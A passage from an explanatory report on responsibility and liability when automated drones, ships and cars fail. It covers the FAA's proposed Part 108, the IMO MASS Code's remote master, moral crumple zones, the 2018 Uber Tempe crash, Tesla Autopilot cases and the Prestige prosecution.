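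One dispute is over how much training coordinators need. Pilot Institute asked the FAA to require them to hold the existing remote pilot certificate plus a new rating for autonomous flights, DroneXL reported. It warned that companies could otherwise get by with minimal training, and noted that airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of instruction even though they never touch an aircraft's controls. Pilot Institute has an interest in the requirement because it sells courses for the remote pilot certificate, but the comparison is a good one, since dispatchers also oversee flights from the ground and share responsibility for them.

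The FAA in effect answers that the operator must make sure its staff are competent, and that riskier operators will need an approved training program. This leaves protection weakest where operations are supposedly simplest. A parcel company with a permit could run 100 drones without the full training program that a certificate requires, although its coordinators would still need their five hours.

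Drone operators also objected. According to DLA Piper's summary of the comments, they feared that the emphasis on simplified controls would rule out hands-on flying. Coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems and could not take the controls as a captain can. One proposal published by DroneXL would keep Part 108 largely as it is for autonomous fleets and add a separate route for low-risk flights that a person controls by hand or programs along a simple path. Those flights would still have a certificated remote pilot in command. This division seems sensible because it reserves the title of pilot for someone who can fly the aircraft. It does not help with autonomous fleets, where the coordinator may see a problem and have no command that fixes it.

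The fiercest argument is over right of way. Today drones must yield to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, they would still yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position electronically, and to all aircraft near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to yield to the drone. Crop-dusting pilots work at the same low altitudes as drones, and the National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents them, said in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger" aircraft like theirs.

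This dispute is also about responsibility. If a crop duster and a drone collide over a field, the only pilot in command is the one in the crop duster, who had a legal duty to avoid a small machine that is hard to see from a moving cockpit. The rule could leave that pilot to blame for a collision that the drone's sensors were better able to prevent. The pilot can regain priority by fitting a transmitter, which is a fair solution for an owner who can afford one but less so for a pilot whose transmitter has just failed. In response to the objection about blame, the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 for these provisions alone.

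The final rule was still under White House review on December 3, 2026, after arriving there on July 10. Congress had given the FAA until December 7 to issue it, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The agency had published the proposal almost a year after an earlier deadline. Ryan also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions. Until a final rule takes effect, a US company that wants to fly drones out of sight still needs a waiver or exemption from the existing rules.

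### When a drone comes down on a parked car

If a delivery drone loses power over a suburb and lands on a parked car, the car's owner will want to know whose it was. Under Part 107, the pilot is normally close enough to see the drone and may well go to the scene. Under the proposed Part 108, the coordinator might be in another state, but the drone would broadcast an identifying signal while flying, the company would have to record which staff it assigned to each flight, and the FAA would already have the supervisor's name. The company would also have to report the accident if the damage exceeded $500. Finding someone would therefore be at least as easy as under Part 107, and the records would identify both the person on duty and the person in charge.

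The further the responsible human is from the aircraft, the less they can do in an emergency. A captain on board can feel an engine vibrate, try to restart it and decide to land on a river instead of a runway. A remote pilot loses the physical cues and depends on a radio link, but can still steer toward an empty field. A coordinator watching several drones might only be able to tell one to land or turn back, if there is time. The proposal mostly relies on earlier decisions about maintenance, routes and the automatic response to a failure. These can prevent far more accidents than a skilled pilot could avert in flight, provided that the designers foresaw the problem. The emergency power in section 91.3 exists for problems that nobody foresaw, and a coordinator with a simplified screen could do little with such a power even if the final rule grants it.

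The supervisor can intervene on a larger scale than an individual pilot. If the drone fell because of a faulty battery, the supervisor could ground every drone that has one. But the FAA's fact sheet makes the supervisor responsible for safety and doesn't mention control of the budget, whereas an accountable executive has both. A supervisor who can't get the money for new batteries has the pilot's title of "final authority" but little actual authority. A company could avoid this by giving the post to a senior executive, though in a large fleet that person would be even further from the flights.

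Deterrence also changes. A pilot on board could die in a crash, and one who breaks the rules can lose the certificate they need to work. A remote pilot faces only the second risk. Part 108 would remove that risk too, because coordinators and supervisors would have no pilot certificate to lose, although the FAA has general powers to seek fines from individuals. Most of the pressure would fall on the company, which could lose the right to fly its whole fleet. This would probably give the company more reason to buy better batteries, but give a tired coordinator less reason to stay alert at the end of a 14-hour day.

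The company's control is also limited. It could buy the service that keeps its drones apart from other aircraft from an "automated data service provider", a separate business approved and regulated by the FAA. As the operator, the company would have to report any failure of that service, but the fault would lie in software it neither wrote nor ran. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, from the industry standards body ASTM, warns that automating operational decisions unsettles existing assumptions about the operator's role. If the company is responsible, the car's owner can pursue a claim against it, but the company would have to take up the fault with its supplier.

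Compensation after an accident has never depended much on the pilot. When passengers are hurt on an international flight, treaty law makes the airline liable, up to a limit, without proof of fault. Small drone businesses are different because the remote pilot is often also the owner, and federal rules don't require these businesses to carry insurance. A delivery company with a fleet is more likely to be able to pay for a new windshield, or for a hospital bill if a drone hits someone. But the highlights in the FAA's fact sheet, which range from cybersecurity to drone lighting, don't include an insurance requirement, while Germany's rules for driverless cars do.

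## Who is the master of a ship without a crew?

Shipping has kept a commander, while the FAA proposes to do without one. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code under which every autonomous ship should have a human master, even when nobody is on board. The master may work from an office ashore, thousands of miles from the ship. Responsibility is therefore much clearer than it is for a driverless car, but some of a master's duties, such as pulling people out of the water, are hard to do from an office.

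### What the law of the sea expects of a master

Like the road traffic treaties, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) binds states. Article 94 requires each country to exercise effective control over ships registered under its flag, though some owners choose a flag because its supervision is light. The country must ensure that a suitably qualified master and officers are in charge of each ship. It must also hold an inquiry if one of its ships has an accident on the high seas that kills or seriously injures foreigners.

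UNCLOS does not state where the master has to be. Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that its drafters had conventional ships in mind but did not make a master's command depend on being on the bridge. On this reading, the test is whether the flag state's arrangements produce qualified and effective control. Governments could therefore move a human master ashore without amending UNCLOS, whereas for driverless cars they amended a treaty so that the car was "deemed" to have a driver.

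The master's independence comes from the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else to prevent the master from making a decision the master judges necessary for safety at sea or for protecting the marine environment. The law therefore protects a master who slows down in a storm and misses a slot in port, even if the company objects.

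Under the duty of rescue in Article 98 of UNCLOS, each country must require the masters of its ships to help anyone they find in danger of being lost at sea, and to go as fast as possible to people in distress once they learn that help is needed. Masters need not seriously endanger their own ship, crew or passengers, and they have to set out for a rescue only when this can reasonably be expected of them.

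SOLAS also makes the International Safety Management (ISM) Code binding. The code requires every shipping company to designate a second person, based ashore, who has direct access to the highest level of management, monitors the safety of each ship, and sees that it gets enough resources and support. The need for this role was obvious after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open in March 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked the company for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had dismissed the request. A designated person could have taken it to the board. However, the designated person only has access to the people who control the money, while aviation's accountable executive controls it directly.

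### A human master in every mode of operation

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on July 1, 2026. It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS when the flag state finds existing rules impractical or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions. It isn't mandatory, so its rules for governments and companies use the word "should."

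Paragraph 8.7.3 calls for a human master "regardless of the mode of operation", with the means to intervene when necessary. The Code defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions. Software may therefore steer the ship or supervise other software, but it cannot be the master. The navigation system should not follow or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it.

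Chapter 14 makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, either on board or in a remote operations center, an office from which people can run some or all of the ship's functions. The master should be on board whenever anyone else is. A ship may have several masters during a voyage, but only one at a time. Before taking over, a new master should have enough time and information to understand the ship's situation, and should know both the ship and the center well. Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on board and in the center should show which one has control.

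These handovers could be frequent. On a conventional ship one person usually remains master for the whole voyage, even while asleep, because the officer on watch can wake them. Under the Code, a master is either on board or at the center, so one who goes home after an eight-hour shift presumably has to hand over command. A 20-day crossing would then take about 60 shifts. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records a concern that such rapid changes could make it hard for a master to exercise authority, although ferries already work this way.

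The Code attaches several conditions to human control:

- **Understandable outputs.** The people in charge should be able to interpret what the system reports and check its decisions.
- **Ample time.** They should have enough time and information to grasp the situation, accept responsibility and take control.
- **Override.** The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of that system.
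- **Logs.** The ship's systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the whole operation, including automated decisions. Investigators should get the data on request.
- **Traceable software.** Auditors should be able to trace software to the companies or other bodies that develop, deploy or operate it.

The last condition matters most for the question of blame, because it lets an investigator look beyond the master to whoever built the system. The minimum logging period of 30 days looks short next to the three years for which California requires robotaxi companies to keep collision data. Under the Code, a flag state may agree to waive the chapter that sets the detailed standard for the override, depending on how the ship will operate, but the general requirement that people be able to override the system applies to every ship.

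Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, works from an advanced draft of the Code and sees a contradiction in it. The Code defines autonomous equipment as equipment that acts without human intervention, but it also requires human oversight, so Friedman doubts that any function could be fully autonomous in practice. The contradiction is milder than Friedman suggests, since a system can run for weeks without intervention while somebody remains able to intervene. But the Code does call for the people in charge to be "always" able and prepared to take over without putting the task at risk. A company that took this literally would need alert, qualified staff around the clock, so it would save much less on wages than the phrase "ship without a crew" suggests.

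### Can one master command several ships?

The Code allows each ship only one master at a time, but it doesn't limit how many ships one master may have. According to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*, governments agreed in April 2023 that a master may be responsible for several autonomous ships at once, under certain conditions. They left IMO's committees to set those conditions, but the Code adopted three years later doesn't include any.

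It does expect a single center to operate several ships. Each ship needs its own document setting out the minimum staff, and every country that issued such a document must approve the center's plan for dividing watches and other tasks. Adding a second ship to a center approved to control one may mean reviewing that approval. The screens should sort alerts by ship and let staff pass one ship's alerts to a colleague, which suggests that the drafters foresaw trouble on two ships at once.

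None of this forbids or expressly permits a flag state to approve one master for five ships. The biggest obstacle is probably the rule on emergencies, under which "dedicated" operators, including the master, should be able to take control of a ship until the emergency is over. A master could hardly do that for two ships if both were on fire at the same time. Delegation would only partly solve this, because the IMO working group agreed in 2024 that a master may delegate certain tasks but not the overriding responsibility and authority. In May 2026, governments decided that the Code needed no separate rules on delegation for now.

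Shipmasters' and seafarers' organizations wanted to postpone the question of whether several ships could share one master. Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft that Germany circulated before that year's IMO session, proposed to keep existing staffing principles in the voluntary code and to study shared masters afterwards, during a trial period. It lists as co-sponsors the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations and the International Transport Workers' Federation, to which seafarers' unions belong, along with four governments and a professional body for mariners.

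On this evidence, these organizations did not oppose a remote master in principle. The draft allowed the master to be ashore if no one was on board, but required the master to be on the ship whenever anyone else was. It also required remote operators to have seafarers' qualifications. The adopted chapter follows the draft closely on these points, but it omits a proposed crew list that would have covered remote operators as well as seafarers. The Code also does not address job losses, which the Cook Islands raised at the adopting session when it asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries.

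### The connection fails during a rescue

Suppose an empty cargo ship is crossing the Atlantic at 12 knots, with its master in a center ashore. A yacht with four people on board begins to sink 24 nautical miles away, and a coast guard station passes the distress call to the center. Article 98 applies, so the master approves a new route and the ship turns toward the yacht. It should arrive in two hours, but the satellite connection fails after one.

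Under the Code, the connection should survive any single failure, so at least two things have gone wrong. The ship should now enter a "fallback state" if it needs one, a response its designers chose in advance, such as stopping and holding position or continuing along a route the master has already approved. Stopping may well be safest for the ship, but it could be fatal for the four people. The Code requires the fallback response to avoid harm to human life and each ship to have a rescue plan, which both count in favor of continuing. But no paragraph of the Code covers a connection that fails during a rescue, so what the ship does depends on whether its designers thought of this and what the flag state approved.

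If the ship continues, it has to stop close to the yacht without hitting it, and the four people have to get themselves aboard with equipment that should work without a crew. On board they should find shelter, instructions and a way to talk to the center, though this may not work while the connection is down. They also become "persons on board", which means the master should be on board as well. The rule has no exception for survivors, although the chapter on rescue is plainly written for a master who stays ashore. This looks like a drafting error, but the rule is meant to keep the people on board safe, and that reason applies especially to four exhausted people on an unfamiliar ship.

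At the 2024 working group, delegates discussed what should happen when a ship with people on board loses its connection. One suggestion, which would not work on an empty ship, was that somebody with a master's qualifications could take over until the connection returned.

The master ashore remains responsible throughout but can only telephone the coast guard and ask for other ships to divert. That is probably enough to comply with Article 98, which requires only what can reasonably be expected. If the connection fails before the distress call, the ship's radio might receive the call, but no human would hear it. Because the duty to go to people in distress depends on the master being informed, the yacht's crew could drown within reach of the ship without its master having broken any rule. A complaint would make more sense against the company that relied on the connection, or the country that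 approved it.

Marine Link reports that governments at IMO's 2025 session decided that uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress. However, the rescue chapter is another that a flag state may agree to waive. Waiving it wouldn't remove the duty under UNCLOS, but it could leave a master with that duty and a ship with no way to lift anyone out of the sea.

### The capability gap

Da Luz thinks the Code points to a more precise danger than the responsibility gap that worries philosophers. In what he calls a capability gap, the law names a master who lacks the information, time, authority or means to do what the role requires. In the failed rescue, everyone knows who the master is, but knowing this doesn't help the people on the yacht.

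Da Luz looks for this gap in four places. Masters need to know whether they can rely on the system's information in current conditions, though they need not follow every step of its computation. They need time, because they can't override an automated maneuver that is over before they see it. They need clear lines of authority between themselves, the remote operators, the company and the center, which are harder to draw when the center runs several ships. Finally, the records must show whether anyone could realistically have intervened.

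The usual answer to a responsibility gap is to name somebody, but this does not close a capability gap and can hide one, since a form with a master's name on it looks complete. Da Luz's argument is therefore an objection to any scheme that stops at designation. It is less clear how the law should respond when a capability gap is discovered. He offers his four points as a way of reading the Code, not as a new legal test, so they would not by themselves excuse a master whose screen froze. Logs could count against that master if they showed that an override existed but not how little time there was to use it. Conventional masters also have gaps in their control, for example when an officer makes a mistake while the master is asleep, but they can usually reach the bridge within minutes.

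A trial period, which IMO calls the experience-building phase, is supposed to show how well the Code works. Da Luz wants it to cover transfers of command between centers, poor connections, alerts from several ships at once, and attempts to override under pressure. He also wants reports of near misses, because a count of voyages without accidents would show little about whether a master could have acted. The governments that adopted the Code ran out of time to design the trial and postponed that work to their December 2026 session.

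According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a mandatory code is to begin in 2028, with adoption by July 1, 2030, and entry into force on January 1, 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption.

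### Who is liable when an empty ship hits a fishing boat

The Code does not settle civil or criminal liability. At the session that adopted it, one government said the preamble should stress liability, possibly including strict liability for the more autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention liability, so older law applies.

Under Article 97 of UNCLOS, only the flag state or a person's own country may prosecute a master, or anyone else in the ship's service, over a collision on the high seas. A Filipino master might command a Liberian-registered ship from a center in Norway. If the ship sank a fishing boat in mid-ocean, the master, the screens and perhaps many of the records would be in Norway, but only Liberia or the Philippines could bring charges. Liberia would also need to supervise an office in Norway. Some delegations raised this difficulty in 2024, and one noted that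 a center, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory. IMO's Legal Committee had already concluded that the two countries would have to make arrangements between themselves, and the working group did not take the matter further.

The fishing boat's owner would normally claim against the shipowner, as after any collision. Under the main collision treaty, from 1910, the shipowner pays only if its ship was at fault. If the collision was accidental or its cause is unknown, each side bears its own losses. A court might treat a breach of the collision rules as fault even if no human made the mistake, but if the software failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, the claimant could face a long dispute over fault. That leaves the claimant worse off than the cyclist in Germany or Britain, who need not prove that anyone was careless.

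Oil spills are simpler, because separate treaties already make shipowners liable without fault and require many of them to insure. Friedman wonders whether a spill caused directly by technology would count as pollution, since UNCLOS defines pollution as something that humans introduce into the sea. But the definition includes indirect introduction, so a company that sends out a ship full of fuel would have trouble arguing that its spill wasn't pollution.

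### How well a master ashore does the four jobs

The regime is best at making someone findable. Each ship has a permanent number and a place on a national register, and its papers under the Code identify the company behind each center that may operate it. The papers do not name the master, so an investigator would have to find out from the company's records who was master at the minute of the accident. There should be exactly one answer, whereas neither California nor Britain can offer a single answer for an empty car.

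A remote master is also better placed to intervene than most people who supervise a driverless car. A large ship in open water often has many minutes to avoid a collision, whereas a car can make an illegal turn in seconds. The master's power begins before departure, with the voyage plan, and the Code protects it with an independent override, though the override depends on the connection to the ship. Working ashore also brings the master closer to the company's managers. That should make it easier to get a faulty sensor replaced, and the designated person may work down the hall, but a manager who wants the ship to keep to its schedule can now pressure the master in person. The Code therefore calls for companies to preserve the master's overriding authority.

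Compensation hardly depends on the master, who could never have paid for a lost cargo or an oil spill. Owners and their insurers pay, and the Code does not affect the strength of a victim's claim.

Masters at sea share the danger with their ships and have sometimes gone to prison after accidents, while a master ashore is deterred only by legal and professional penalties. But remote operators should be qualified to at least the international standard for seafarers, so they have a professional certificate to lose, unlike the flight coordinators in the FAA's proposal. Companies risk having the flag state refuse or withdraw a ship's certificate. Until the Code becomes binding, though, a flag state can choose not to apply it and approve an uncrewed ship on other terms, as long as it respects the treaties that already bind it.

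## When automation fails, is the blame put on the person who could have prevented it?

A ship's master who has neither the time nor the means to intervene still holds the position, and after an accident investigators may well start with the person named on the form. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how the human operator can then absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the people who built and ran it. The term comes from car design, where a crumple zone protects the driver by deforming in a crash and absorbing the force.

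A moral crumple zone forms when people hold an operator responsible for the failure of an automated system that the operator had only limited control over. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the way the system divides work between human and machine can lead people to blame the operator even if no one intends to frame them.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot, which needs airspeed readings, handed control to the crew. A junior pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. Lowering the nose would have ended the stall, and the aircraft was high enough to recover. But neither pilot could feel through the control stick what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was at its most extreme angle and resumed each time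 a pilot lowered it, so the correct move set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

French investigators listed the cockpit's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, along with the crew's mistakes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

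Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The certificate does not cover how well the pilot and the software work together, so if a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Section 91.3 of the US aviation rules still makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the whole flight.

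The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were in a similar position in 1979. They turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown by shutting off the emergency pumps cooling the reactor. They thought there was too much water in the system, and the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor. Leaving the pumps on would have prevented the meltdown, but the operators had little way of knowing that.

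Operators are not always blamed when automation fails. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while the screen indicated that no dose had been delivered. Patients sued the manufacturer, and The New York Times attributed one man's death to a computer mistake in a headline. Elish suggests that the technicians avoided blame because they could not see that anything was wrong, and because months of inquiry had already pointed to the machine by the time the accidents became widely known. She expects crumple zones to form mostly in the first days after a dramatic accident, when reporters know little beyond who was at the controls. Her evidence comes mainly from press coverage, and she leaves legal liability aside, so her cases show more about public blame than about who goes to court.

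### Less than six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and the software, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

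The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It looks for causes and does not assign legal fault. From the car's own data, its investigators reconstructed how the software classified Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
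|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
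| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It then assumed that the object was standing still or, if classified as a vehicle or a bicycle, would follow its lane. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who intend to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's training department taught operators to look out for them.

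The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within Uber's braking limit of about 0.7 g. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If a crash still looked unavoidable after that second, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

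The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But when a British research center restaged the crash with a dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal.

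Vasquez was watching a television show on her phone. Her eyes were on the bottom of the center console, where the phone was, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

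The operator told investigators she had been looking at the tablet that displayed the software's status. Elish, who wrote before the NTSB had finished its work, treated this as possible, but the tablet's records show that the operator did not touch it and that it displayed no alerts. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer driving the car slowly could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

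Vasquez could probably have prevented the death, but so could several other people. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The second person's main job was to record the software's mistakes, but they also watched the road and could notice a colleague looking at a phone. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. It knew that some of them broke the rule against phones, because it had caught 18 between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no disciplinary record, and had received a performance award.

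The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause of the crash. It blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for three contributing causes: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of safeguards against operator complacency. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine. In an added statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He argued that operators relax after many uneventful trips, and he accused Uber of the same complacency for deciding it no longer needed a second person.

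### Who went to court for Herzberg's death

The prosecutor in Phoenix had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so another Arizona county reviewed the case against the company. In March 2019 that county's prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Wamsley in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that she sent the question of charging Vasquez back to Phoenix and recommended that the police gather more evidence, because the video of the crash probably did not accurately show what had happened. The NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture eight months later.

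Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and on July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary from the Arizona State Law Journal, the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanor if she completed her probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

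The same commentary asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but Vasquez would have had at least two seconds if she had been looking. A better argument in her favor is that Uber gave her a task that people do badly, watching a machine that almost never fails, and then removed most of the other protections. The NTSB made much the same point when it called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

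Elish's concept therefore fits only part of the case. If a moral crumple zone requires an operator who could not have done much, Vasquez was not in one. The concept fits better if it requires only that blame be out of proportion to each party's control. Uber's engineers and managers had months to consider the braking design and whether to use a second operator, and no court convicted any of them. In the first week, while the causes were still unclear, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

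### Two drivers on Autopilot

Vasquez was an employee testing an experimental car, but most people who supervise automated driving do so in a car they bought. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the person at the wheel must pay attention and legally remains the driver.

On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. The car ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad, but not Tesla, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, which leads to a conviction without an admission of guilt, and in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

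It is hard to describe Riad as powerless, because he could have braked at any time. Tesla had not yet released a function that would stop the car at red lights, so the car reached a limit he was supposed to know about rather than failing unexpectedly. At a hearing, though, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, while the data showed that nobody had touched the brake in the six minutes before the crash. Evidently, a driver could easily satisfy the car's main attention check without paying attention. A criminal case against the driver alone gave no one much reason to examine that design choice.

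A civil case over an earlier crash did examine Tesla's choices. On April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami.

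Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame. His foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla said no car of that time would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had led them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if he made a mistake.

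In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. These damages punish a defendant's own conduct and do not depend on its share of the compensation. Tesla therefore owed a total of $243 million, even though the jury considered it less responsible for the crash than the other party.

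Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. According to Fortune (2025), it warned that letting the award stand would "chill innovation" and harm road safety, and other carmakers worried that juries would hold them responsible even when a driver had been reckless. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla that July, listed the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects to the size of the punitive award and to any legal requirement that carmakers install safety features that are not standard in the industry.

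The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that cap would be about $128 million.

Another supporter of the appeal, the Washington Legal Foundation, bases its argument on the driver's larger share of the blame. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), its lawyer Jay DeSanto points out that the jury found McGee "primarily responsible" and concludes that the punitive award has no legal basis. There may be good reasons to reduce the award, but this is a weak one. The jury could consistently believe that McGee did more to cause this crash and that Tesla had knowingly taken risks with many drivers. If a driver's carelessness were enough to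 protect the maker from punishment, makers whose systems encourage carelessness would face the least risk of punishment, because almost every crash would involve a careless driver.

The outcomes in Gardena and Key Largo differ partly because the first case was criminal and the second civil. A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty and cannot assign part of the guilt to a company that wasn't charged. A civil jury in Florida has to divide responsibility among those who contributed to the harm. The contrast shows that a court can take the driver's mistake seriously and still examine the design of the car. Because the proceedings differed, it doesn't show that Florida's jurors thought worse of Tesla than California's prosecutors did.

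### Shipmasters who went to jail

Shipping has a long history of blaming one identifiable person. Its cases show what can happen to a designated responsible human when the harm is enormous and the other people involved are abroad or in government. But they concern command rather than automation, so they are not evidence of how courts will treat people who supervise software.

In November 2002 a storm damaged the *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker carrying about 77,000 tonnes of fuel oil, off Galicia in northwestern Spain. Its Greek master, Apostolos Mangouras, asked for shelter to try to stabilize the ship. The Spanish authorities instead ordered it out to sea, where it broke in two after six days and caused one of Europe's worst oil spills. Spain jailed Mangouras, who was 67, for 83 days, until the ship's insurer paid bail of €3 million. He challenged the amount at the European Court of Human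 Rights, which ruled against him in 2010 by ten votes to seven.

The Spanish courts disagreed about how much blame the captain deserved. In 2013 a court in Galicia acquitted him of environmental crime and convicted him only of disobeying the authorities, because he had delayed accepting a tow. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court found him guilty of recklessly causing the damage, largely because he had sailed a heavily loaded ship that he knew was in poor condition. It sentenced him to two years in prison. The official who had sent the ship out to sea was acquitted.

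Mangouras could have refused to sail, and the law protects masters who refuse. But he had no control over how the owners had maintained the ship for 26 years, and he could not make Spain open a port. The Supreme Court also held the owner and the insurer liable for compensation, though only the master received a prison sentence.

His case was unusual in scale, but many masters have faced prosecution. A survey of 3,480 seafarers, published in 2013 by Seafarers' Rights International, a research center in London, found that nearly a quarter of the masters who responded had faced criminal charges, compared with about 8 percent of all respondents. Participation was voluntary, and seafarers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true proportions could be lower. The survey also counted charges rather than convictions and included offenses unrelated to accidents. Even so, the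 gap between masters and respondents overall suggests that being in command makes prosecution more likely.

A country can detain a ship's master only if the master is within reach. If the *Prestige* had been an uncrewed ship with its master in an office in Norway, Spain would have had nobody on board to arrest. It would probably have pursued the ship's owner and insurer first, and later asked Norway to hand over the master.

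### How people divide blame in experiments

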